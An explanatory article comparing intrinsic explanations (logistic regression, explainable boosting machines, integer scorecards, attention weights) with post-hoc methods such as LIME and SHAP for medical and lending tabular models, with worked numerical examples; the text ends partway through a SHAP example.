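# Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations of high-stakes tabular models: additive models, attention weights and SHAP

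## Two ways to explain a model of tabular data

A tabular model predicts an outcome from a row of named features, such as age, income or the result of a blood test. Hospitals use these models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default. Doctors, loan officers and the people being scored often want to know what produced a given score. Sometimes the law requires an explanation. In the United States, a lender who turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

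Developers can explain a model of tabular data in two ways. They can choose a model whose own parts show how each feature contributed to the result (an intrinsic explanation), or they can train a model without regard to how easy it is to interpret and then apply a separate explanation method to it (a post-hoc explanation). Some neural networks also contain attention weights, which seem to explain the result without a separate method. Researchers sometimes classify these weights as intrinsic explanations and sometimes as post-hoc ones.

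One row of a hospital's table might describe a patient about to be discharged, with an age of 70, a creatinine level of 2.2 mg/dL (a blood measure of kidney function) and an earlier admission in the past year. The outcome to predict is whether the patient returns within 30 days. A row of a lender's table might describe a loan applicant with an income of $38,000, three years in the current job and one missed payment, and the outcome is whether the applicant defaults. Each column has its own unit and meaning, and the order of the columns carries no information, unlike the arrangement of pixels in a photograph.

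### The models and their scores

Logistic regression, a long-standing tool of medical research, multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. The sum is in log-odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(1/3), or about −1.1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds z back to a probability p.

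Suppose, with invented coefficients, that a readmission model starts from log-odds of −6.5 and adds 0.05 per year of age, 0.5 per unit of creatinine and 0.8 for an earlier admission. For the patient above, the sum is −6.5 + 3.5 + 1.1 + 0.8 = −1.1, a probability of 25%. Without the earlier admission it would be −1.9, or 13%, so the admission adds 12 percentage points. For a sicker patient whose log-odds would otherwise be 0, the same 0.8 raises the probability from 50% to 69%. Contributions that add up in log-odds do not add up in probabilities, so a reader of any list of contributions needs to know which scale it uses.

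An additive model keeps the sum but replaces the straight lines with curves, so risk can stay flat until age sixty and climb afterwards. Some of its terms may depend on a pair of features. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its terms by boosting, which adds many small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, use the same procedure with larger trees. A single tree may then test age, creatinine and earlier admissions in turn, so the total no longer separates into one readable term per feature.

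Neural networks with attention learn to compute weighted averages whose non-negative weights, called attention weights, depend on the row. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) processes a row in several steps and at each step applies a set of attention weights, called the feature mask, to the input features. The FT-Transformer, another network for tables, turns every feature into a vector and then uses attention to mix the vectors.

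Tabular foundation models, the newest family, also use attention. A developer pretrains the network, often on synthetic tables alone. The user then supplies labelled rows and a new row, and the network outputs a prediction in one pass without changing its parameters. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) describe a version that represents each cell separately and alternates between attention among the features of a row and attention among the rows of a column.

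These models now lead the standard benchmarks. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having overtaken boosted trees, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks first of 89 entries on TabArena, a widely used comparison. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on very large tables, and when the test rows come from a later period or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs found no such advantage on tables of up to 100,000 rows. That result matters to hospitals and lenders because they use models on patients and applicants who arrive after the training data was collected.

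### Intrinsic and post-hoc, local and global

An intrinsic explanation comes directly from the parts of the model that compute the prediction. For example, the sum −6.5 + 3.5 + 1.1 + 0.8 is an intrinsic explanation because it is the model's calculation. A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate procedure on a model after training.

The line between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations is not always clear. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar points out that even logistic regression needs some processing after training before its effects can be read as changes in probability. Boosted trees are usually considered hard to interpret, but they become something like an additive model if each tree is limited to one split. An intrinsic explanation can also be too long to use. A regression with 800 features has 800 exact contributions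 for each patient, which is more than a doctor will read.

Most post-hoc explanations of tabular models are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it counted in a prediction. SHAP, the most common attribution method, uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction among the features. It needs a rule for what the model would output if only some of the features were known, and more than one rule is defensible. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every attribution method depends on some choice of this kind.

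A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one summarises the model over many predictions. In the readmission model, the coefficient of 0.5 for creatinine is global, while the contribution of 1.1 is specific to this patient. The two kinds of explanation can rank features differently. For example, a missed payment may account for most of one applicant's refusal even though income counts for more across all the bank's customers. Analysts often build a global explanation by averaging the absolute values of each feature's local attributions over a dataset.

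LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the other post-hoc method in most comparisons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it. LIME makes several thousand randomly altered copies of the row, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original row. It chooses the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, where f is the original model and the weight π(z) shrinks with distance from the row. A cap on the number of features keeps g short, and the coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME needs only the outputs of f, so it works on any model. Its main limit, which the 2016 paper also states, is that a linear model may not describe f faithfully if f is highly non-linear even close to the row. The explanation can also change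 when new random copies are drawn, an uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to someone who knows the field. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two, although an explanation can have either without the other.

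A faithful explanation can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the outcome. A faithful explanation of a model trained on it would put that number near the top. No doctor would accept that as a medical reason, but the explanation would be useful because it reveals that the model is broken.

It is harder to notice when an explanation looks plausible but misdescribes the model. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods on four public healthcare tables. On one of them, about diabetic eye disease, it applied LIME to a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees). LIME's linear approximation assigned the same label as the forest in 54% of cases, on a task with only two labels. The probabilities were closer, with an average gap of about 0.17, but a gap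 of that size is enough to change the label of any case near the decision threshold. For many of these patients, LIME's list of reasons therefore described a model that disagreed with the forest. An eye specialist could not tell this from the list if it named the lesions that specialists look for.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge takes the stated reasons for a reoffending score at face value. They also argue that human approval can't be used to measure faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier with a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the predictions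 with the nicer highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

Faithfulness also concerns the model rather than the world. A faithful explanation of the readmission model shows that an earlier admission added 0.8 to the score, but not whether earlier admissions cause later ones. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not settle that causal question.

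Reasonable tests of faithfulness can disagree. Suppose a loan model starts everyone at a risk of 0.2, adds 0.6 for a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, and adds 0.1 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three marks scores 0.9. One explanation names the bankruptcy, and another names the short history. A test called sufficiency keeps only the named feature and measures how much of the score remains. The bankruptcy alone gives 0.8 and the short history alone gives 0.3, so the first explanation does better. A test called comprehensiveness removes the named feature and measures how far the score falls. Removing the bankruptcy leaves the score at 0.9, because the court judgment is still there, while removing the short history lowers it to 0.8, so the second explanation does better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between these two tests and between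 each of them and a third. They advise choosing a test that suits the explanation's claim and its intended use. Readers of a study that reports "faithfulness" therefore need to know which test it used.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random sampling or the training run changes slightly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures the effect of input changes as the largest difference between a row's explanation and that of any row within a small distance of it. A score of zero means perfect stability, and any constant explanation achieves it. If a bank sent every refused applicant the same letter, giving income as the main reason and employment as the second, its explanations would be perfectly stable but contain no information about any particular applicant.

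The experiment by Qureshi and colleagues contains a milder real case. They added a little random noise to the rows of a breast cancer table and measured how much TabNet's feature masks changed. The average change was zero to four decimal places. Yet the same TabNet classified only 43% of the test cases correctly, against 98% for an EBM. They had trained it with default settings on a table of 569 rows, so the result doesn't show how accurate TabNet is in general, but it does show that a model can have a good stability score and still classify poorly.

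Faithful explanations can be unstable. Suppose a decision tree splits patients at a creatinine level of 2.0 and applies entirely different criteria on each side. Patients at 1.9 and 2.1 then get different explanations, both of them exact. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) states the general rule that when a model is its own explanation, the explanation is exactly as sensitive as the model. With a post-hoc method, one can average the explanations of neighbouring rows to make them more stable, but the average may describe none of the rows well. However, Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging improved both stability and faithfulness in most of their experiments.

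### Where attention belongs

TabNet multiplies each feature by its weight in the mask, so a feature with a weight of zero at some step contributes nothing at that step. Because the weights are part of the computation, Qureshi and colleagues put TabNet in the same class as the EBM. *T-MoXAI* (2026), a framework for explaining medical models, also classifies attention as intrinsic interpretability, though it notes doubts about faithfulness. Oh and Jin instead list attention attribution as a post-hoc method, along with SHAP and LIME.

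Both classifications are partly right, because the weights are intrinsic to the model but someone has to interpret them as the relevance of each feature. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by its coefficient and then only adds the products, so each product is the feature's whole effect. TabNet passes the weighted features through further layers, which can amplify, cancel or combine them. Arık and Pfister acknowledge that a mask weight would correspond to the feature's importance if the later processing were linear, which it is not. A weight is also never negative, so a large weight on creatinine does not show whether the test result raised or lowered the patient's risk.

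Attention weights are also harder to interpret in networks that stack several layers of attention, such as the FT-Transformer. By the later layers, the vector for one input may already contain information from other inputs, so a weight on the "income" vector may partly be a weight on age. Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe this problem for language models in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

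Attention-based relevance scores may still be right, but they need evidence, and some developers have looked for it. The FT-Transformer's developers compared its attention map with integrated gradients, a post-hoc attribution method, and according to *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), the two rankings of features agreed closely on some real datasets. López-García and colleagues tested their own model's attention-derived scores on synthetic tables where they knew which features carried the signal. This is a stronger check, because another attribution method could be wrong in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the label "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify with the same tests that post-hoc methods have to pass.

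## How additive models and scorecards explain themselves

An additive model's score is a sum, so anyone who has the terms can verify that claim by adding them up and comparing the total with the model's output.

An additive model with pairwise terms has the formula

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p. The link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up, usually log-odds. β₀ is the intercept. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature's main effect, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features.

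A model needs a pair term when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia deaths in which cancer was associated with the highest risk in the youngest patients and with less risk in older ones, while risk rose with age among patients without cancer. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot reproduce this pattern. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a small number of pair terms but no larger interactions, because a reader can still view a pair as a heat map.

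### Training an EBM

The explainable boosting machine is a fast implementation of that design. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *InterpretML*, a paper about Microsoft's open-source package of the same name.

Training starts by sorting each feature's values into bins. For a numerical feature, the software divides the range into intervals, up to 1,024 by default. Categorical features are binned too. Missing values get their own bin. All patients in the same bin receive the same contribution from that feature.

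Boosting then fills in a score for every bin. The software takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small tree to the model's current errors. By default the tree makes a single cut, so it gives one value to patients below some age and another to those above it. The software multiplies these values by a low learning rate (0.015 for classification, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page) and adds them to the age scores. It then does the same for the next feature, and keeps cycling through the features until predictions on held-out rows stop improving.

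Small steps, taken on each feature in turn, let overlapping features share the credit. Blood urea and creatinine, for example, both reflect kidney function. If the software took one large step on urea first, little error would remain for creatinine to explain, and the order of the columns would decide which feature got the credit.

Strict rotation stopped being the default in February 2024, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page. The software now mixes rotation with greedy steps, which update the feature that currently offers the largest improvement. Training begins with a smoothing phase that sets the rough shape of each curve. The page includes a warning that the curves may differ from those of earlier versions, so two EBMs trained on the same table with different releases may not match.

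The software repeats the boosting on 14 random subsets of the rows, called outer bags, and averages the scores in each bin. The spread among the bags gives error bars, which are useful when a curve has an odd shape. In the pneumonia model, which used 100 bags, the risk appeared to drop after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting because the error bars there were wide and very few patients were that old.

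The software adds pairs of features after fitting the main effects. FAST, a method from Lou and colleagues, ranks all the candidate pairs quickly. For each pair, it places one cut on each feature, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries every combination of cuts and records how much the best one reduces the squared error. If elderly patients with high urea die more often than the two separate curves predict, the errors in that group will average above zero and the pair will rank high. The software gives the top pairs their own tables, with at most 64 bins per feature, and fits these by boosting too. The current default for classification is three times as many pairs as features.

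The last step is to add up the trees for each feature and store the totals. Every tree for age depends only on age, so thousands of them add up to one number per age bin. The finished model is a set of lookup tables and an intercept. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page shows the full contents of a toy model trained on three rows, each with a country and a number. The intercept is 450, the entry for Fiji is 84.55, and the entry for numbers between 7.5 and 8.5 is 15.45. The prediction for a row with Fiji and 8 is the sum of all three, 550.

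### One prediction, term by term

Take an invented EBM that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying from age, blood pressure and urea, with one pair term. For one patient the tables contain these values:

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Blood pressure | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Urea | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Age and urea together | +0.2 | −0.6 |

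The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35.

To make this prediction, the software looks up the four contributions, adds them to the intercept and converts the total to a probability. The explanation is exact because it consists of these same numbers. It doesn't rely on a second model that could disagree with the first, as LIME's linear model disagreed with the random forest in the eye-disease experiment. Anyone can also work out how changing a feature would change the prediction. If the patient's urea were at a level that contributes zero in both tables that use it, the total would be −1.4 and the probability about 0.20.

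Caruana and colleagues shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, and add the difference to the intercept. The +0.9 for age is therefore relative to the average patient in the training data. If a geriatric hospital trained a model on its own, older patients, the same person could get a smaller contribution from age and a larger intercept, even if age affected risk in the same way. The +0.2 belongs to age and urea jointly. The EBM lists it separately, whereas SHAP has to split it between the two features.

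In some models, readable curves produce only part of the prediction. The NAMformer, which Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) present in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, adds one curve per feature to the output of a transformer that processes all the features together. The curves' contributions therefore do not add up to the prediction, and readers cannot inspect the transformer's output in the same way.

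### The asthma term

Caruana and colleagues give the best-known example of how such a list can be useful. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

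Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule that asthma lowered risk was dangerous as a guide to admission, because asthma patients who stayed at home would be at much higher risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They knew several ways to correct that error, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing one coefficient.

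Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of ten pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. In 2015, before today's tabular foundation models existed, it slightly outperformed logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on this task. When they looked through the graphs of the terms, the second graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma.

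The graphs also revealed similar patterns that the project had missed. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease, perhaps because these patients also got care sooner. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary on the American Association for the Advancement of Science website, Caruana adds heart disease to these examples. The old rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had known to look for those patterns. The heart-rate graph showed no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

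A developer can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Deleting it gives a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, and doesn't push predictions up or down overall because the term averages zero. Redrawing it can make asthma raise the predicted risk, but an expert has to choose by how much, because the dataset contains few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Either edit would probably make the model look slightly worse on test records from the same hospitals, where asthma patients did survive more often.

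Whether the original term is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually receive. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care. The explanation was faithful in both cases, but only someone with medical knowledge could see that the term was unsafe for the doctor's use.

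A developer has to edit the model after training for the edit to be reliable. If they removed the asthma column and retrained the model, correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. InterpretML similarly recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to only rise or only fall, because boosting may otherwise compensate through a correlated feature and hide the problem.

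### Scorecards with whole-number points

A scorecard, or risk score, is a much smaller additive model. It has a handful of yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points, and a table that converts the total to a risk. The format is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a parole score that gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points, and describes such scores as the standard type of model in medicine and criminal justice.

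One of their clinical examples is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes count one point each, and an earlier stroke counts two. A 78-year-old with hypertension and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The name gives the initial of each factor and the two points for stroke, which helps a doctor compute or check a score from memory.

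Experts have traditionally made scorecards either without data or by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression. Rounding can badly distort the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of a regression with coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest feature then counts no more than the third strongest, and half the features drop out.

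RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises the same training error as logistic regression, plus a penalty for every feature on the card. Researchers have used it to build a score for seizures in intensive care and a questionnaire for adult ADHD. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web tool built around RiskSLIM for medical professionals without training in machine learning. However, RiskSLIM is slow because it repeatedly divides the space of possible cards into smaller regions, and the number of regions still to examine grows exponentially with the number of features.

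FasterRisk skips the exhaustive search and finishes in minutes on a laptop. It first looks for a good model with few features and ordinary decimal coefficients, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then collects other small models that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's coefficients by many different factors and rounds the results one at a time, so that each choice can offset earlier rounding errors. The conversion table accounts for the multiplier, so the user sees only small integers. The output is a set of scorecards of similar quality, from which an expert can pick the one that makes the most medical sense.

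One of these cards estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who have had a biopsy:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (clearly outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

A 65-year-old with an irregular, circumscribed lesion scores 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, which the card's table converts to a risk of 50.0%. A 59-year-old with the same lesion scores −1, or 28.6%. The card's explanation is exact in both cases, but a jump of 21 percentage points at age 60 is medically implausible. An EBM could spread the increase over many years, while the scorecard gives up that detail to fit on an index card.

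### Correlated features and causes

The asthma term is an extreme example of how an explanation can be faithful to the model without being causal. An additive model learns its curves from correlations in the training data, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of correlated features that stayed in the model. A curve for urea therefore holds only for a model that also contains creatinine, age and every other feature in the table.

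Correlated features can also make one cause look like several small ones. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict readmission within 30 days. For one patient, whose predicted probability was 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient visits ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. These contributions ranged from 0.21 to 0.31 and added up to about 1.1. A doctor would probably regard them as a single fact, that the patient keeps coming back, and someone who read only the individual bars could easily underestimate its effect.

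Correlated features can also produce false pairs. Suppose risk depends on a combination of age and urea, and creatinine closely follows urea. Age and creatinine will then also look like an interacting pair, and the software may select them first. Lou and colleagues expect the false pair to fade if the developer refits the model after each addition, but refitting takes a lot of computation on large tables, and their faster procedure relaxes this requirement. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran R, 2023) describes two known weaknesses of EBMs: spurious interactions with redundant features, and single features that dominate all the pairs. The paper proposes alternative ways to select features and reports better predictions and more stable selection on three benchmark datasets.

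### Purifying the pairs

The list of contributions is exact but not unique, because a developer can move part of a pair term into the main effects, or the reverse, without changing any prediction. In the example above, the +0.2 for age and urea could be part of the age curve instead, and the probability would still be 0.35.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how badly this can mislead. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score of patients who are both elderly and high in urea, and nothing for anyone else. Each row of this table describes that same model:

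| Version | Intercept | Elderly (no / yes) | High urea (no / yes) | Pair (neither / one / both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 / +1 | 0 / +1 | 0 / −1 / −1 |
| Purified | +0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 / +0.25 |

A reader of version A would conclude that neither feature matters alone but the combination is harmful, while a reader of version B would think each feature is harmful and the pair term offsets some of the harm.

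Purification allows a pair term to contain only what the main effects cannot express. The algorithm subtracts the average of each row of the pair's table from that row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding feature. It does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It then subtracts each main effect's average and adds it to the intercept. Versions A and B both end up as the purified version. InterpretML includes the algorithm as the function *purify*.

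EBM training already reduces the problem by fitting main effects before pairs, but Lengerich and colleagues found that this is not always enough. On intensive-care data, purification hardly changed an EBM's age curve but considerably changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature in many pairs. The problem is worse in trees that learn single features and pairs together. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified effect for the pair of latitude and longitude was highest in the Pacific Ocean, wrongly suggesting that the most expensive property was there.

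The rule does not specify how to weight the averages. The purified table above assumes that all four kinds of patient are equally common, and weights from the actual data would give different terms. In the intensive-care model, different weights produced different urea curves around a level of 50. In models trained on criminal-risk scores, the choice of weights changed the size of the main effects, sometimes a great deal. A purified term therefore has a definite meaning only for a given population, and anyone who publishes the curves should state which population they used for the weights.

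### The number of terms

A doctor can read five contributions, but the pneumonia model has 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues would still show all of them to an expert. With today's default settings, an EBM on the same 46 features could have 138 pairs, or 184 terms in total. According to InterpretML's documentation, more pairs tend to improve accuracy, but the best regression results come with 25 to 50 times as many pairs as features, which is too many to interpret. Its suggested approach is to train with more pairs than one wants and then drop the least important.

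Dropping pairs does not help when there are many features. The readmission model used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms by their contribution to a patient's risk, and they show the top six for each of three patients. They consider the sorted terms informative to a medical expert and note that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient.

Their figures also show how much a short list can omit. For the patient with the many hospital visits, the six largest contributions add up to about 1.5 log-odds units. The predicted probability of 93% is almost 5 units above the average readmission rate of 8.9%, so the six displayed reasons account for less than a third of the difference. The rest is spread over terms that the doctor does not see.

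## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

Large boosted tree models don't have lookup tables like an EBM's, but SHAP can still list each feature's contribution to each of their predictions. It calculates how the prediction changes as more features become known. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The name is short for Shapley Additive Explanations, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction.

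### The Shapley formula

With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The value function v(S) is what the model would output if only the features in S were known. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i also becomes known.

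The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the features in S are known when i arrives, if the features become known one at a time in random order. Of the M! possible orders, |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! put exactly the features in S before i, because those features can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. The SHAP value is therefore the average change that i makes over all orders. With age, creatinine and earlier admissions as the features, the SHAP value for creatinine is a weighted average of four changes. The weights are 1/3 for adding creatinine when nothing else is known, 1/6 each for adding it to age alone or to earlier admissions alone, and 1/3 for adding it last.

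Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the prediction minus the reference, v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

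Sarpong and Commey outline why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Any value function is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every feature in some group is known and zero otherwise. In each game, features outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and those inside get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a feature's total attribution is the sum of its shares across the games. An effect that requires three features together is therefore always split equally among them.

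Averaging over orders can change how much of a prediction each feature is given. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, either one adds 20 if it becomes known first and 40 if it becomes known second, so each gets a SHAP value of 30. An older method followed only the order of the tree's own splits, fever and then cough, and gave fever 20 and cough 40. The researchers then added 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough, which put cough at the top of the tree. Cough now mattered more, and its SHAP value rose from 30 to 35, but the older method cut its share from 40 to 25. Lundberg and Lee call a method consistent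 if a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The researchers also showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the average risk and the patient's risk among the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer.

### Four ways to treat a feature as unknown

The axioms apply to v but don't specify how to get it from a trained model. Most models need a value in every column, so the software must fill in values for the unknown features. In this table, x_S is the row's own values of the known features, and E is an average.

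| Value function | v(S) | Source of the unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, r) | One reference row r |
| Marginal (interventional) | E[f(x_S, X)] | Random rows of a background dataset |
| Conditional (observational) | E[f(X), given X_S = x_S] | Rows that match the known features |
| Counterfactual | E[f(x_S, X′)] | Similar rows that got the opposite outcome |

A fixed baseline, such as a row of zeros or averages, requires only one model run per set of features, but the result depends heavily on the chosen row.

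For a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the readmission model from the first section, creatinine has a coefficient of 0.5 and the patient's level is 2.2. If the average level in the background data is 1.2, the SHAP value is 0.5 × (2.2 − 1.2) = 0.5. The creatinine term in the model's own sum is larger, 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, because it is measured from zero, which is not a realistic level for a patient.

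The conditional version accounts for correlations between features. If age is the only known feature and the patient is 70, this version averages the model's predictions over the creatinine levels of 70-year-olds, whereas the marginal version averages them over the creatinine levels of all patients.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, proposed the counterfactual version of SHAP for people who want to reverse a decision. Suppose a linear lending model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.05 for every $1,000 of income. A refused applicant earns $38,000, and the average in the training data is $35,000. Marginal SHAP gives income a value of −0.15, so income appears to help the applicant. If similar applicants who got loans earn $42,000 on average, counterfactual SHAP gives +0.20, and income becomes a reason for the refusal. Both values are correct,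 but they compare the applicant with different groups. Albini and colleagues also add an arrow to each feature, because a SHAP value alone does not show whether the applicant should raise or lower that feature. On three public datasets, their method scored highest on a measure they had designed to assess how useful an explanation is for reversing a decision.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight variants with fraud analysts and others. Two are marginal, but they fill in the unknown columns differently. One copies all of them from the same background row, which preserves their correlations with each other, and the other draws each column separately.

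### How an interaction disappears

With a fixed baseline of zeros, the model f = x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ outputs 0 when both features are at baseline, 1 when only one is set to 1, and 6 when both are. For a row where both features equal 1, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be set. Feature 1 adds 1 if it is set first and 5 if it is set second, so it gets 3. Feature 2 also gets 3.

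The model g = 3x₁ + 3x₂ has no interaction, and its SHAP values for this row are also 3 and 3. But resetting x₁ to zero lowers the output of g by 3 and the output of f by 5. A doctor or loan officer who sees only the SHAP values cannot tell which kind of model produced them.

The split also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first feature never changes, so it gets 0 and the second gets the remaining 5.

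Lundberg, Erion and Lee propose SHAP interaction values as a remedy. These form a matrix with main effects on the diagonal and pair effects elsewhere. For f, each main effect is 1, and the interaction of 4 is split evenly, with 2 in each off-diagonal cell. The matrix restores the information that an EBM gives in its pair terms, but it has M² entries, and most SHAP charts show only the M totals.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

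Suppose a lender's model is f = 2x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 for a particular applicant. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction for this applicant is 2.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only in the row for x₂. The marginal version fills in x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0. The conditional version fills in x₁ only from people with x₂ = 1. Because the two features are correlated, the average of x₁ in that group is 0.8, so the expected output is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

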